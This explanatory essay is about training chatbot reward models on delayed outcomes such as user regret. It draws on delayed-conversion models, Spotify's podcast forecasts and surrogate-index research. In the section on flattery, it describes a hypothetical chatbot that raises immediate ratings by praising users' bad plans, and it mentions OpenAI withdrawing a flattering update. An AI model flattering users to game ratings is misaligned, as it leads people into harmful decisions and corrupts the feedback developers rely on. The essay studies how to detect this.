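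Chapelle's method fits p and m by maximizing the probability of the data collected so far. A user who reported regret on day d contributes a factor of p × exp(−d/m)/m to that probability, and a user who is still silent after t days contributes a factor of 1 − p(1 − exp(−t/m)). Both p and m can vary with what the developer knows about the user and the advice. According to *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), developers discard the delay model after training and keep only the model that predicts p.

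The exponential formula assumes that reports come fastest right after the advice, but gym members may feel no regret until the second monthly bill arrives. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) instead learns the distribution of delays from the data. Both versions treat permanent silence as a "no", so they are better suited to returns and cancellations, which a company records anyway, than to surveys, which some users never answer.

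### Newer models of delay

An early count can't distinguish rare regret from slow regret. If 12 percent of users have reported regret after a week, the eventual figure could be 30 percent with a mean delay of 14 days, or 15 percent with a mean delay of four and a half. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) separates the eventual rate from the delay by learning from two streams of advertising data. One records whether each click has led to a purchase by the end of a short, fixed wait. The other records the delay of every purchase as it arrives, including purchases from much older clicks. Dividing the early purchase rate by the share of purchases that arrive within the wait gives the eventual rate.

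A change in the number of users can distort estimates of how long labels take to arrive. Suppose half of all regrets take one day and half take ten, and a chatbot gained 100 users ten days ago and 1,000 yesterday. About 91 percent of the regrets arriving today will come from yesterday's users, so the average delay will look much shorter than it is. *TWICE* corrects for this by estimating how many purchases each past day's clicks will eventually produce. In a test on the Kwai advertising system, it raised purchases and other conversions by 2.1 percent and revenue by 1.9 percent, and the company then used it for all traffic.

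Refunds are closer to regret than purchases are. Luo, Li and colleagues studied refunds on the Chinese shopping app Taobao in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026). Labels there can be delayed twice, because customers may take time to buy a product and then more time to request a refund. A recommendation therefore looks worse than it is if the customer will buy later, and better than it is if a customer who has bought will later request a refund. One of their models predicted the chance of a purchase and the chance of a refund separately, then combined them. It overestimated the number of purchases that customers would keep by 4 percent, compared with 24 percent for a model that predicted kept purchases directly. The two models ranked products about equally well.

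Developers could likewise predict separately whether a user will follow advice and whether she will then regret it, but they would need to wait long enough for regret to appear. When Luo and colleagues analyzed how kept purchases vary from hour to hour, they counted refunds within a six-day window, although they note that refunds can come weeks after a purchase.

### Which answer caused the result?

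Suppose a user's satisfaction after three months is the sum of the effects of 40 conversations, and those effects vary equally and independently. Each conversation then accounts for a fortieth of the variation in satisfaction. To measure the effect of changing one answer, a developer would need about 40 times as many users as they would if satisfaction depended on that conversation alone.

The streaming company Spotify reduces this problem by predicting whether a listener will return to a recommended podcast, which is much easier to trace to the recommendation than whether she will stay with Spotify. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes the system, which is built on the idea that good recommendations help people form lasting habits with particular shows.

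In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) credit a podcast recommendation with all of a user's listening to that show over the next 60 days, provided she clicks on the recommendation and listens. If she ignores it and later finds the show by searching, the recommendation gets no credit. This rule must often be wrong about individual users, since she may have searched because she remembered the recommendation, or clicked on a show she would have found anyway. A chatbot developer could use a similar rule by asking only about the decision that an answer recommended.

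Developers can find out which version of a chatbot is better by randomly assigning users to versions for several months and comparing the groups. But the comparison won't identify the answers responsible for the difference, which is what a reward model has to learn.

### Predicting two months from one week

Spotify's earlier system needed 60 days of data to measure whether listeners stuck with a new podcast, and until then it used a fixed default estimate. Having hundreds of millions of users doesn't shorten that wait. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues instead forecast the 60-day result from the days observed so far. Their model uses the complete records of older podcasts to learn how early listening relates to later listening, and it updates its forecast for each new podcast as more data comes in.

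The forecasts become useful quickly. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in an earlier paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, found that eight days of listening data from enough people explained 50 percent of the variance in podcasts' long-term averages, and a month of data explained 95 percent. Explaining 50 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. Suppose older podcasts averaged 4 days of listening with a standard deviation of 2, and a new podcast's listening is one standard deviation above average after eight days. The forecast is 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.4 days, and the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.4.

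McDonald and colleagues also simulated a system that learned only from whether listeners came back on the second day. It did about as well as the forecasts for a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on podcasts that were not the best in the long run.

Spotify tested the forecasts for two months on hundreds of millions of users. The control group's recommendations also aimed at 60-day listening but used only complete records.

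| Change compared with the control group | Recent podcasts | All podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts tried, per recommendation seen | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
| Days of listening over 60 days, per recommendation seen | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days, per recommendation seen | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

After further tests, Spotify adopted the method for its podcast recommendations. Across all podcasts, the number of new podcasts people tried fell slightly while the long-term measures rose, so a company that judged the change by the immediate measure might have rejected it.

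Regret will usually be harder to forecast than podcast listening. The first eight days of listening count toward the 60-day total, whereas regret about a career change may not show at all in the first month. The method also needs complete records to learn from. In simulations without what it had learned from older podcasts, it did about as badly as waiting. Habitual listening also doesn't show that someone is glad to have the habit.

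### When flattery raises the early measure

An early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025, first circulated as a working paper in 2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction. They use an older dataset, which contains both early measurements and eventual outcomes, to learn a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measurements. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment, which has only early measurements, and compare the average prediction in the treatment and control groups.

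The difference equals the true long-term effect under three conditions. The experiment must assign people fairly, for example at random. The relationship between early measurements and outcomes must be the same in both sets of data. And the early measurements must account for the whole effect, so that once we know them, a person's group doesn't help us predict her outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that we can't jointly test these conditions with the available data, because nobody has seen the experiment's long-term outcomes.

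Flattery violates the last condition. Suppose that in a chatbot's older data, each extra star in the immediate rating goes with an extra half star of satisfaction six months later. A new version raises immediate ratings by 0.4 stars, so the index predicts a gain of 0.2 stars in later satisfaction. But the new version got the higher ratings by praising users' bad plans. The ratings reflected how much users enjoyed the praise, but not that it led some of them to carry out those plans, which lowered average satisfaction by 0.3 stars six months later.

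A second surrogate can help. Suppose reviewers also measure the share of answers that contain undeserved praise, and that in the older data, among equally rated answers, each 10-point increase in that share goes with later satisfaction that is 0.2 stars lower. If the new version raises the share by 25 points, the index becomes 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 2.5 = −0.3, which is correct. Athey and colleagues make the same point about clickbait ads, which raise clicks without raising purchases. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a second surrogate probably reduces the error.

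A surrogate can also fail because something else affects both the early and later measurements. Cheerful users may give high ratings now and in six months whatever the advice, so the older data exaggerate how much raising today's rating would raise the later one. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of the surrogate paradox, in which the early measure rises while the later one falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a way to adjust for such hidden causes.

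### How often do surrogates fail?

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a Californian job training program. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the relationship between early and long-term results from three others. With six quarters of data, the index came close to Riverside's nine-year effect on employment. Its standard errors were 35 percent smaller because it leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the training.

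*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions drawn from 14 days of data with the results after 63 days in 200 experiments at Netflix. About 95 percent agreed, but this overstates how well the early data performed, because two measurements agree easily when neither shows a clear effect. The early data identified only 65 to 79 percent of the changes that were worth launching based on the 63-day results.

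*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, who largely agreed that effects seldom change direction over time. It is often hard to find a better surrogate for a long-term measure than its own early value. But the experts named exceptions, including changes to the quality of content. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, people spent less time there at first and more after a year. Flattery lowers the quality of a chatbot's answers, so it belongs among these exceptions, and the generally good record of surrogates is little reason to trust them to predict its long-term effects.

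### Labels about an older chatbot

A company that updates its chatbot every month and surveys users after six months receives judgments on a model six versions old. These are still useful for training a reward model, because it scores answers regardless of which version wrote them. But the current version may write answers unlike any in the old data. The world may also have changed, so advice to fix a mortgage rate could have been excellent last year but poor today.

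Predictions also become less reliable over time. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, a team finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict activity on day 60 well. Long experiments have a related problem because companies often keep updating the version they are testing. A six-month result then reflects several versions, so it is hard to tell what the latest one contributed. A company can avoid this by keeping a small group of users on an unchanged version, though those users miss any improvements.

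### Waiting, predicting and simulating

| Method | What it must assume | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the later label | Enough people answer, and their answers still apply | The chatbot or the world has changed |
| Predict the label from early measures | The early measures carry the whole effect, and the old relationship still holds | Flattery raises the prediction but lowers the result |
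| Simulate the result and the label | The simulator knows what will happen and how people will feel about it | The simulator and the chatbot share a false belief |

Waiting for the labels requires the weakest assumptions about how the world works, but it is too slow to be the only method. Predicting takes days and simulating takes minutes, but neither shows when its assumptions are false.

A small sample of true long-term labels can reveal when predicted ratings are wrong. Suppose a developer predicts an average later rating of 4.2 for version A of a chatbot and 4.0 for version B. Six months after the advice, the developer surveys 400 randomly chosen users of each version, and they rate A 3.7 and B 3.9, which reverses the ranking. If individual predictions are typically off by about one star, each average has a margin of error of only 0.1. A few hundred labels are far from enough to train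 a reward model that covers every kind of advice, but they are enough to check an average. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a similar check in business, which compared an index with actual revenue after 18 months. The index passed the check, while choosing whom to target by revenue in the first six months did not detectably beat existing practice.

The developer has to keep sampling because training pushes the system toward answers that the prediction or simulation rates too highly, and last year's sample contains few of those. The developer should also keep these labels out of the training data so that they remain an independent check.

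Sigerson and colleagues warn that if a company takes early and late ratings from the same users, chance differences between the experimental groups will affect both and make the surrogate look better than it is. The company can avoid this by taking early ratings from a random half of the users and late ratings from the other half. They also warn that companies tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have little evidence of how well their surrogates detect harm. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but a company in that position could still ask the update's users months later how the advice turned out.
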